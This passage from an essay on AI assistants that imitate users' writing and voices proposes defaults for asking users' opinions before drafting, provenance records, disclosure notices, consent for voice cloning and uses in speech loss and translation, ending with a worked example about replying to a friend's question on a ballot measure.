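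OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Some people also find out what they think by reacting to a draft. The assistant should therefore ask only about opinions, promises and personal judgements that the user hasn't already supplied. It shouldn't ask before writing a message that says Ana will be ten minutes late. If she wants help making up her mind, it could set out several positions in its own style, so they look like material to consider.

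Asking first is a sensible precaution, but no experiment described here has tested whether it prevents opinions from shifting. It probably won't be enough by itself, since Röttger and colleagues' models exaggerated opinions the writers had already given them. An assistant should find out which side Ana is on and how strongly she holds her view. It should also leave out arguments she didn't give unless it clearly marks them as suggestions.

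### Records, notices and consent

A provenance record would help Ana later, when she can no longer tell which ideas were hers. In the AI Memory Gap experiment, people often mistook the chatbot's ideas for their own when they had written the sentences themselves. A record showing only who typed each word would not have revealed this mistake, because it would have attributed the whole passage to them. A useful record would keep Ana's instructions, the assistant's suggestions and their order, so she could see that the assistant raised the point about the shops before she had mentioned shops.

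The same record could embarrass Ana if an employer or a court demanded it, because it would contain the half-formed remarks she deleted. It should therefore stay on her devices or under encryption she controls, and she should be able to delete the record itself. Its purpose is to help her remember, not to prove her honesty to somebody else, though a teacher might complain that a record the writer can delete proves nothing. People who expect others to inspect their records may also avoid asking the assistant for help with difficult subjects.

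Deciding what to tell recipients is harder, because disclosure can reduce their trust in senders who are honest about using AI. If assistants added a notice even when they had only corrected a comma, recipients would soon ignore it, as they ignore "Sent from my iPhone". The notice could also expose people who use writing tools because of a disability. But Tom has an interest in knowing whether Ana wrote her apology, and style imitation removes the clues he might have used to tell.

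The default could depend on how much the sender contributed. If nobody reviewed a message before it went out, it should carry a visible notice, because no person has yet taken responsibility for its content. Live conversations, in text or by phone, should also carry a notice, but a short statement at the start is enough. If Ana reviewed the draft, the assistant could let her decide whether to include a notice, but remind her to consider one when the message is an apology, a reference or something else that depends on her own effort or judgement. Routine messages that she has checked need no notice. Some senders will ignore the reminders, so this default protects Tom less than labelling every message would, though he might ignore those labels too.

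These features all depend on the user's data, and consent to one use of it should not cover the others. Ana's voice needs extra care because she can't change it if it is stolen, as she could a password. The assistant should ask separately before it clones her voice, builds a style profile or uses either one to communicate with other people.

When consent requests are separate, people click "agree" to make them go away. Asking only when the user first tries a feature would help, since the purpose is then obvious. A real option to delete would also help. One practical reason to imitate Ana from samples or a stored profile is that the company can erase them. If it fine-tunes a model on her writing, it has to delete the adapted version too, and removing her influence from a model trained on many people's messages would be much harder.

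Consent should also cover which messages the assistant learns from. Ana's inbox contains Tom's writing as well as hers, and her sent mail may include many old AI drafts. An assistant that learned from those drafts would imitate itself and gradually drift from her style, much as repeated cloning pushed voices further from the originals. The assistant could avoid this by using the provenance record to learn only from messages she wrote without help.

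### Speech loss, translation and language learning

For someone who has lost their speech, a cloned voice is often the best default. Announcing before every sentence that the voice is synthetic would be insulting, and it is usually unnecessary because listeners can see the device. The person should still choose the voice, because some people prefer a synthetic voice they have used for years to a copy of the one they lost.

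Deletion rules also need adjusting. A limit of three years after a person's last interaction protects most users from forgotten databases, but it could destroy an irreplaceable recording made before an illness. The company should offer the person a copy to keep and ask before deleting its own. Suggested sentence completions can still attribute words to the person that they didn't intend, as one did with Weinberg, so a provenance record would be useful there too.

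When an assistant translates, the speaker has already supplied the opinion, so the assistant needn't ask for it. A cloned voice helps listeners follow who is talking in a meeting. But speakers may be unable to check the translation, so when the exact wording matters, they should be able to see it translated back into their own language. Listeners should know that software produced both the translation and the voice.

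Language learning reverses the usual aim, because when a system repeats a learner's sentence in better English, the learner is supposed to make the new sentence their own. Hearing it in a clone of their own voice may help. It is normal for learners to forget where a useful phrase came from, as children do when learning to talk. But learners need an accurate idea of their own ability, so the system should keep their original attempts and include some practice without corrections.

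### Paternalism and blandness

These defaults are hardly paternalistic if Ana can change them in a few seconds. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* defines the term roughly as interfering with someone's liberty of action for their own good. A default that she could change only after dismissing five warnings might fit that definition, and a company has no obvious business interfering if an adult likes hearing her own voice or sending drafts unread. The company still has to choose some default, because imitating Ana unless she objects is also a default.

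The charge of paternalism has more force against features that keep questioning her after she has decided. If she tells the assistant to draft opinions from her old messages without asking, it should explain the risk once and then comply, as both companies' rules on respecting users' decisions suggest. The only default she shouldn't be able to switch off entirely is the notice on live conversations that the assistant conducts alone. That notice protects Tom, so requiring it isn't paternalistic towards her.

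Companies could also ask people what they want. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, compared their views with its rules and made some changes. A similar survey on imitation should include people who receive the messages, since users alone would probably underrate disclosure. It should also let participants try the features for a few weeks, because people fail to notice or predict many of the effects.

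The other objection is that assistants which don't imitate their users will make everyone sound the same. If a hundred million people send drafts in one polite, confident style, the loss is real, especially for people whose own writing is furthest from the standard. But imitation is a weaker remedy than it appears. Models imitated informal writing poorly, people's edited drafts still resembled one another, and cloning software weakened the accents it was supposed to copy.

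Keeping more of the user's own sentences would do more to preserve variety. If Ana types "cant do sat, knees gone again", the assistant could fix the spelling, suggest adding another date and leave the rest alone. OpenAI's rule against unrequested changes when a model transforms text already supports this approach, as does Anthropic's essay example. The assistant would write full drafts only for people who ask for them or have written nothing yet.

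### A friend asks about a ballot measure

Suppose Tom emails Ana to ask what she thinks of a ballot measure that would raise the city's sales tax to pay for late-night buses. She tells her assistant, "Reply to Tom." The assistant has years of her messages, including several complaints about walking home after the last bus.

An assistant that drafts immediately might write, in her style, that she's voting yes because she's sick of limping home at midnight. It would be a plausible guess. But her complaints show only that she wants later buses, and she may object to a sales tax because it falls hardest on people with little money. If a is the probability that the assistant guesses her position correctly and c the probability that she corrects a wrong guess, the chance that she sends an opinion she didn't hold is

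(1 − a)(1 − c).

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, that is 10 per cent. (These figures and the next ones are invented for illustration.)

The mistakes could also favour one side. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same question, and half support the measure. If the assistant writes "yes" for 30 per cent of the opponents and "no" for 10 per cent of the supporters, and each group corrects half of the mistakes, 75 opponents will send a yes and 25 supporters will send a no. Their friends will receive 550 yeses and 450 noes, although the senders were evenly divided. Some senders may later adopt the opinion they sent, and the mistakes would then affect the vote as well.

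Under the defaults proposed here, the assistant would first ask Ana, in its own voice, whether she has a view on the measure. If she says "yes to buses, not sure about the tax", she has given it nearly the whole reply. The assistant can draft two sentences from that, in her style if she has chosen that setting, but it must keep the "not sure", because a stronger ending might read better but would take a position on the tax that she hasn't taken.

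If she hasn't thought about it, she could tell Tom so, or ask the assistant for help. It would then set out how much the tax would raise, who would pay it, which routes would run later, and the best arguments on each side. The assistant would use its ordinary style, and a voice other than hers if she is listening while she cooks. Once she has decided, she would briefly give her reasons before seeing a draft. The provenance record would show that the argument about low earners came from the summary, in case she later wonders how she came to care about it.

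She could also reply, "Just say yes, I can't be bothered." That is her decision, so the assistant should write a short yes without inventing reasons. Tom doesn't need to be told about the assistant in any of these cases, because Ana supplied the answer and checked the message, though she might mention the summary if he asks how she decided.

If Ana has turned on automatic replies and is asleep when Tom's email arrives, the assistant has no answer to give. It can tell Tom, as itself, that Ana will reply in the morning.
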